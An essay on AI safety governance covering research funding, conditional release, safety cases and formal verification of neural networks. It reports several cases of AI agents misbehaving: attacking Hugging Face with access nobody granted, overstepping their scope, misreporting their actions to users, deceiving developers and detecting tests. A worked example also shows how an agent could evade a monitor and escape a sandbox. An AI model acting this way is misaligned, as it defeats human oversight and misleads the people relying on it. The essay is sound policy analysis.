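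The best argument for continued deployment is that a model's safety depends on facts outside the model. A criminal might use AI to steal passwords from a company's staff. The software searches social media, picks out targets and writes each one a friendly email. None of these tasks is harmful alone, and the model has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send the email. A developer could study that model for years without showing that nobody can misuse it. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training do more to prevent the theft, and they also work against fraudsters who don't use AI.

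Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a classification from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before anyone is harmed, and liability applies afterwards. Resilience combines action before and after harm, because people prepare in advance to limit damage they can't predict. All four authors think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment.

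Narayanan and Kapoor do take research seriously. They compare the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI to the risk that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, which astronomers put at about 2% in early 2025 before further measurements resolved the doubt. They argue that the AI risk may turn out to be zero and that research can clarify it. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because AI firms keep making the systems under study more powerful, while measuring an asteroid doesn't change its path.

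I find their account of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, less convincing than their account of misuse.

 

Supporters of continued deployment expect an organisation to trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would soon be switched off. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they gained access that nobody had given them. Resilience still helps in such a case, because a well-defended network is harder for both people and AI agents to break into.

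There is also a political argument for research over restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count beliefs about AI catastrophe among these. Unlike a licence requirement, a research grant doesn't limit freedom, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the grant.

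*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that restrictions can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for a few months at most. The two authors want governments to use those months to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. They also concede that governments' work on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that federal action is missing even on measures both camps support, such as auditing. This is a serious problem for their position, because if governments don't invest in resilience, the proposal amounts to continued deployment alone.

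### Accountability instead of a pause

Some early opponents of the 2023 pause letter were severe critics of the industry. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for regulation that would require firms to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their products produce.

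This argument opposes the pause as a remedy but only partly supports continued deployment. Much like supporters of a halt, the four researchers say companies are responsible for making safe tools. They didn't ask for more research money. They warned that many academics in the field were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", which is a reason to care about who funds safety research as well as how much funding it gets.

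### What to do with the extra time

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives the best-known argument that a halt can come too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he always asked what anyone would do with the extra time from the pause proposed in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so experimenting on them to study the risks of advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology.

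By September 2026 he had changed his answer. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He also had new reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a group of misaligned agents would do. He fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power within six to twelve months. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

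Amodei wants pacing, under which training and deployment would continue more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

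His answer about 2023 doesn't account for the signatories' wish for time to agree on safety protocols and outside oversight. People can build such institutions without a capable model to study. Amodei now proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access. Nothing about GPT-4 would have prevented companies from arranging this three years earlier.

His answer about 2026 also strengthens his opponents' case for a halt to training. If researchers already have models rich enough to occupy them for years, they don't need stronger ones. Lifland (2026) draws roughly this conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts that anyone will learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in a year or two, even if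 AI speeds up the research, and thinks that very low risk requires many years. Neither man can point to a completed research programme of this kind to estimate how long one takes.

### What the money would buy, and who would pay

The money would fund several kinds of research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Evaluation researchers study how to measure dangerous behaviour and how far to trust the measurements. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour steady when inputs are strange or hostile, and verification researchers aim for mathematical proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would add studies of how criminals actually use AI, because existing incident databases rely on what journalists happen to report.

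Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an ambitious programme, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), to build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees and have at least one organisation use such a system in practice. Dalrymple notes that these guarantees receive very little research effort, even compared with AI safety as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a separate fund, the Alignment Project, with partners that include companies and charities.

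The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* proposes the largest sum for the United States, $1.5 billion of coordinated investment over five years. The money would fund neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, for uses where a failure could hurt people. The institute argues that today's general-purpose models can't meet the standard for such uses. Successful research would therefore give hospitals or power companies a different kind of system, but it might do little to make the chatbots already on sale safer.

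| Funder | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation and partners | Grants for safe learning systems, 2023 | $10.9 million |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, launched in 2024 | £59 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project, at its launch in July 2025 | £15 million |
| US government, as proposed by New Lines Institute | Neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses | $1.5 billion over five years |

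Spending on capability is much larger. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in the United States at $109 billion in 2024. The New Lines proposal comes to $300 million a year, less than 0.3% of that. The comparison is rough, because private investment also pays for buildings and for products that only use AI, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

The firms' own contribution is harder to judge. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean 5% or 40%. Janků and colleagues say safety gets only a fraction of what the industry spends on capability, whereas in pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and two dozen co-authors proposed in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders devote at least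 a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

### Whether research changes what firms do

Funding research doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results, as the steamboat case shows, and it can become an excuse not to act. In January 1954, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by promising, in newspaper advertisements across the country, to fund research into the link. They did so, but kept selling cigarettes for decades while insisting that the science was unsettled. AI firms have behaved better in one respect, since they publish damaging findings about their own models. But a firm that can always point to ongoing research never has to specify which findings would make it halt deployment.

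Firms can also abandon the research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A binding spending rule would have prevented this, but such a rule goes beyond funding into regulation.

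Another objection is that some safety research makes models more capable without making them safer. Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined each of many language models' results on standard tests into a single score for general capability, then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety tests. On many safety tests, the two rose together. One was TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to check whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A firm could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and present the increase as progress on safety.

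Such work is still useful despite the overlap, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But a budget labelled "safety" may pay for improvements the firm would have made anyway. Funders can reduce this problem by favouring work whose results don't improve automatically as models grow. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) uses "safetywashing" differently, for reviews that let companies continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. A large research budget could serve the same purpose in public debate.

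### Whether safety research enables the danger

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, goes further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that any method of controlling AI will be probabilistic and so will sometimes fail. A method that usually works would not be enough, in his view, because a superintelligent system would exploit the smallest flaw. He concludes that research into such methods does harm, because it encourages developers to build more powerful systems in the belief that someone will find a solution in time.

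Hunt put this to Leike, who was then at OpenAI. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not, depending on how the technology develops. Hunt also asked Roman Yampolskiy, who co-authored *We have no science of safe AI* although he believes that humans will never control superintelligence. Yampolskiy guessed that research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

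The overall risk is the chance that someone builds a superintelligent system multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. Research makes a built system less dangerous but, by Hunt's argument, also makes building one more likely, so whether Hunt is right depends on the size of each effect. With Yampolskiy's guess, research lowers the chance that a built system causes a catastrophe from 99% to 98%. Research then does net harm if it makes building the system even 2% more likely. For example, if the chance of building it rises from 50% to 51%, the overall risk rises from 49.5% to just under 50%. If research instead cut the chance that a built system causes a catastrophe from 20% to 5%, the overall risk would fall from 10% to 5%, even if the chance of building the system rose from 50% to 100%.

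So Hunt's conclusion depends on safety research barely working. He thinks it barely works because he expects AI to become superintelligent "essentially overnight", leaving no time to correct mistakes. He wrote after November 2023 and wondered whether this had already happened at OpenAI. It hadn't, and developers have since had three years of failures to learn from. The acceleration Amodei describes is a reason not to dismiss the worry, but it is still far slower than overnight. Hunt also offers no evidence that research makes firms build more, and commercial competition would probably keep them building without the research.

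### Combining a halt with research

The most obvious reply to this position is that firms could halt deployment and still fund research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that the proposed pause on training would not stop all AI research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats restraint and research as complementary. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) lists progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain capability as three separate factors in developing AI safely.

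Most supporters of a halt agree that research is valuable, so supporters of continued deployment need other arguments. They can argue that researchers learn things from products in use that they couldn't learn in a laboratory. They can also point out that AI firms pay for much of their safety research with money from customers. Halting new releases would reduce that income over time, and withdrawing existing products would end most of it at once. Governments could replace the money, but the sums they have offered so far are small.

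Research might make a halt easier to agree on. Dalrymple models AI developers as players in a game who each decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. If the safe route takes decades and earns almost nothing along the way, each player does better by racing ahead. If it takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, he calculates that each player does best to take the safe route as long as the others do. ARIA's programme was partly meant to persuade governments and companies that the safe route is that short.

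## The case for releasing each model only on stated evidence

Conditional release addresses what a firm should do when its next model is ready, a question that neither a research grant nor a court order settles. Before the firm finishes the model, someone writes down what evidence would justify releasing it, and the firm can release the model only if it produces that evidence.

Releasing each model only on stated evidence keeps the burden of proof on the firm, where supporters of a halt want it. But the standard accepts some remaining risk, and a careful developer could meet it, at least in principle.

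The standard should be written before the model is finished, because a finished model is hard to judge impartially. By then the firm has spent a fortune on it, rivals are about to release their own, and people in that position are good at finding excuses for a disappointing test result. They will find it harder to dispute a standard that they, or preferably somebody else, wrote a year earlier.

AI firms already do something like this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The policy makes release conditional, but the word "sufficiently" leaves most of the standard undefined,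 and nobody outside the company has a say in whether a model meets it.

### What drug and aircraft regulators accept

An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Since then companies have had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. The FDA still approves chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse. It approves each drug for stated uses. It also makes mistakes. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and five years later the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it because a trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

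Under American aviation rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in official guidance as about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

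Such calculations are only as reliable as the people who check them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees. A flight-control program that relied on a single sensor then forced down the noses of two planes, and both crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

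Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes to model AI regulation on the FAA. Frontier models would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that failed. The analogy works for the legal powers but less well for the evidence of safety. An aircraft engineer knows roughly how often a pump fails and has good reason to think that two pumps will fail independently, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

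Medicine is closer in this respect, because the FDA will approve a drug based on how patients fare even if nobody understands how it works. But Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. AI firms would have to either meet a standard of evidence within weeks or release models much less often, which people who want to slow AI down would consider an advantage.

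### How a safety case works

Safety cases are a way to present evidence about a system that nobody can certify with one standard test. The claim is only that the system is "acceptably safe" in one particular context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

Suppose a software company wants an AI agent to fix bugs and expects to give it 100,000 tasks a year. The agent will work on a copy of the company's code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A second program, the monitor, will read everything the agent does and stop it if something looks wrong. Before testing starts, the company and its insurer agree to accept at most one break-in to a system outside the sandbox every 50 years, on average.

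| Part of the case | Contents for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this use, the agent will break into an outside system less than once in 50 years |
| Argument | A break-in requires the agent to attempt one, the monitor to miss the attempt and the sandbox to fail |
| Evidence | In tests, the agent attempted a break-in once in 10,000 tasks, the monitor missed 1 staged attempt in 10, and the sandbox failed against 1 in 100 |
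| Assumptions | Real tasks resemble the test tasks, the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, the monitor and sandbox fail independently, and nobody gives the agent extra access |
| Independent challenge | Outsiders try to fool the monitor, escape from the sandbox and find routes to a break-in that the argument leaves out |

The company multiplies these rates to estimate how often break-ins will happen. A hundred thousand tasks produce 10 attempts a year, the monitor misses one of them, and the sandbox fails to stop one in a hundred of those the monitor misses. That makes 0.01 break-ins a year, or one every 100 years, which is well within the standard.

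An outside reviewer then questions the assumption of independence. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to disguise what it is doing. If the monitor misses every attempt that defeats the sandbox, it adds no protection. Ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, then give one break-in every 10 years, which fails the standard by a factor of five. The tests and the agent are the same as before, but the verdict has changed because of one assumption that is easy to overlook.

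The company now knows to spend its money on testing the monitor against sophisticated escapes, or on disconnecting the sandbox from every network so that the agent has less to break into. The case no longer applies if an engineer later gives the agent a password to the live customer database, or if the company replaces the model with a newer one, however good the original tests were.

A real case would have dozens of branches, and its figures would be far more open to dispute, especially the very small ones, which are hard to establish by testing. But people could see what they were disputing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share such cases, support outside reviewers, and consider using the cases to check compliance with any future regulation.

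### The Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards on its list "open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them.

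Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, generalises the problem in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

This problem is probably worse for AI firms than it was for the Nimrod team. The engineers who write the safety case may have spent a year on the model, they may own shares in the company, and the launch date may already be set. Leveson's alternative would help, but it also depends on motivation, because a team that would rather not find hazards can stop looking early.

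The usual remedies are to have someone other than the case's author write the strongest objections to it, require the author to answer them in writing, and have a reviewer with no stake in the launch read both. Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be short enough to read and suggested calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

### OpenAI's guidelines and review stages

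OpenAI adopted several of these remedies in the autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

These guidelines cover training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before a firm continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Most discussions of conditional release would place the check later, but an earlier one makes sense after the attack on Hugging Face, which involved experimental models inside the company.

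Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team behind a training run writes the case, explaining how the team shapes the model's behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. A colleague from another team then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company is supposed to start pausing every run that relies on that case.

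OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies the approach to a model's whole life. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The model needs a review before employees may use it and another before the public may. Staff test its alignment and watch it closely during internal deployment, then add protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale before public release.

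On paper this is a serious procedure, and the written dissent is what Leveson's criticism calls for. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and the procedure relies on employees who are willing to annoy their superiors. There is some evidence that they have become less willing. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's norms at the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the time the guidelines appeared. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wants AI firms to work with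 the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI also confirmed the best-known example of a firm applying a release standard to its own model. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled that release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open the next day.

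Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was better than its predecessor in some respects but fell short in two. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, quotes her description of them: "scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". In other words, the model did more than people had asked without checking with them, and it didn't tell them accurately what it had done. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cites reports that it was more deceptive than earlier versions. The two faults are worse together, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if the agent reports it.

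Jain also said that an agent trained to stay strictly within its instructions may give up at the first obstacle. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for an agent that finishes its work. A standard written beforehand is supposed to settle that kind of decision.

Experts mostly welcomed the cancellation but objected to how OpenAI had reached the decision. Barez told the Science Media Centre that the company hadn't publicly defined "scope" or "authorization", and that outsiders needed a way to learn how it made such decisions. Kate Devlin of King's College London said that technology companies, rather than regulators, still "get to decide what is safe". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that caution hurts a firm commercially. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals that are behind have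 every reason to release theirs.

David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was not reassured, and Sunil quotes him saying developers have "only unreliable heuristics, not principled solutions" for predicting and controlling their models. If he is right, an honest safety case for a very capable agent would fail today, and conditional release would amount to a halt. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether anyone could currently write a good safety case for a frontier model.

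The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a disqualifying fault and that the company will sometimes give up a launch because of one. A single case can't establish how many faults the tests miss or what other firms would do with the same results. Outsiders also can't tell whether the standard was high enough, because they wouldn't hear about a model that barely met it or know if someone had quietly lowered it.

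GPT-6 Astra, meanwhile, stayed on sale. Jackson notes that the UK AI Security Institute published worrying findings about it on the day of the cancellation. In simulations, it had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had invented identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A release standard that applies only to new models doesn't address faults that testers find in a model already released. Drug regulators review medicines already on the market for this reason, and Amodei's proposed power to reverse a release would serve the same purpose for AI.

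OpenAI intended to keep the same underlying model and train the faults out of later versions. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release suggests that OpenAI judged this version good enough, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the two faults are gone.

Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the problem's cause, and that developers need evidence of improvement beyond those tests. Outsiders could gather such evidence by running OpenAI's September tests, along with new tests for the same two faults, on all three Astra models.

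### Proposals for a common standard

If OpenAI alone holds back a model, its customers can buy a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore want rules that bind every frontier developer.

Of the two proposals, Amodei's in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is closer to ordinary product regulation. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in those areas. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects.

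In November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, and outsiders would test the models and audit the companies. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as they have begun to do at Anthropic. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The final principle is to pace the frontier as a whole.

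The first two principles are conditional release in the usual sense. The others apply before the public gets a model, as does the most specific proposal, that a firm wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it influences its successor. It wouldn't slow progress much by itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six.

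OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a firm would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

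To measure progress towards the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually come next in a passage, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage, its perplexity is about 2.8. This means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

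Perplexity takes little compute to measure and leaves little room for dispute once firms have agreed on the text and how to divide it into tokens. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But it is a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of that time beat people at this task, and those models were clearly not superintelligent. Perplexity can also miss dangerous skills. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a firm could produce a much more dangerous agent without crossing a perplexity threshold.

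The larger gaps concern enforcement. Altman and Brockman propose a standard but, as Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that firms respect it, or what would happen to a firm that didn't.

### What the law requires now

No American state makes a developer show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws, and Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency legislation.

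| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | Must they show safety before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
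| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In part, but no regulator has to approve the release |

SB 53 is a transparency law, but it also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. A company that promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk can be penalized for breaking that promise. But the company writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

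New York nearly adopted a release condition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An annual audit is useful, but a firm that releases a model every month or two will release several between audits.

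The European Union comes closest to conditional release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice set criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether a model meets them before putting it on the market, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both the code and California's law. The code includes a standard set beforehand and evidence to support each release, but the developer writes the standard and decides whether the model meets it.

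### Too weak, or too convenient for the leading firms

Eli Lifland thinks proposals like Amodei's fall well short of what is needed. He believes that reaching very low risk will take many years of work, far longer than a wait of 60 to 90 days. A check before public release also comes too late if the danger arises in training or internal use, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Supporters of conditional release can reply that the check can happen well before release. OpenAI's guidelines place one before reinforcement learning, and its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest, "Critical" level of capability. Supporters can also make the standard as strict as they like. If Lifland is right about the state of the science, no superintelligent system will meet a properly strict standard for years. Firms will have to wait,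 but unlike in an open-ended pause, they will know what standard they have to meet.

This reply is sound in theory but assumes that regulators would keep the standard strict. A regulator that rejects every model for three years will face heavy pressure from companies, customers and probably its own government. Lifland has reason to fear that it would lower the standard, and that the public would then trust dangerous models because they had official approval. A halt would face similar pressure, but ending it would be a highly visible public decision, whereas a regulator can weaken a technical threshold without many people noticing.

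Other critics think such rules would go too far and would favour established firms. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was attacking the company's support for state-level regulation, but his charge applies more strongly to a licence to release models, since established firms can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones.

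The proposed rules exempt small companies. New York's law, like California's, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Amodei also asks for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A rule isn't wrong just because it would benefit Anthropic. Strict inspections also benefit airlines with good safety records.

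Sacks's worry is more convincing when applied to what the standard requires. Suppose a safety case must include monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model. Anthropic and OpenAI can meet that condition because they run their best models on their own servers, but a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can't, however well the model behaves. There may be good safety reasons for such a condition, but it would also remove a class of cheaper competitors and benefit the firms that had helped to write it.

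The choice of testers raises a similar problem. If developers choose and pay private evaluators, those evaluators have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Barez, who wants independent oversight, told the Science Media Centre that people still need to work out how to use outside evaluators without letting companies capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead the rule-making. A government could reduce both problems by assigning evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and letting developers comment on the standard but not draft it.

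## Whether the safety of such a system can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof would be the best evidence a developer could offer under conditional release. Testers learn how a model behaves only on the inputs they try, whereas a proof covers every input in a given range, including those nobody has thought of. In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely, such as "the output never exceeds 0.15", and prove that the system has it for every input in that range.

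Programmers have used mathematical proofs to verify compilers and the cores of operating systems. People wrote those programs line by line and had a reason for each line. A neural network consists of numbers produced by training, so a proof about it has to work directly with those numbers.

### A proof about two units

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Consider a network with one input, x, and two units whose sum is the output:

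$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$$

Suppose a network takes a number x between 0.4 and 0.6 and outputs its distance from 0.5, and an output above 0.15 would be dangerous. The network is safe, because its output is at most 0.1. A network with millions of units is too complex to check at a glance, so verification software calculates bounds on its output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest value of each unit and adds them up.

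| Range of x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Over the whole range the method gives a bound of 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.15, so it fails to prove the property even though the property holds. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x. An output of 0.2 would require x to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. If the software splits the range at 0.5, one unit is always zero in each half. Each half then has a bound of 0.1, which proves that the output stays below 0.15.

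Splitting can take a great deal of computation. Each unit is either on or off, so every extra unit can double the number of cases, and n units can produce 2^n of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most think none exists.

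That result describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that split cases only when necessary and could often ignore most of the units. They used it on 45 prototype networks for warning unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each had 300 units, which allow up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. The program still proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course.

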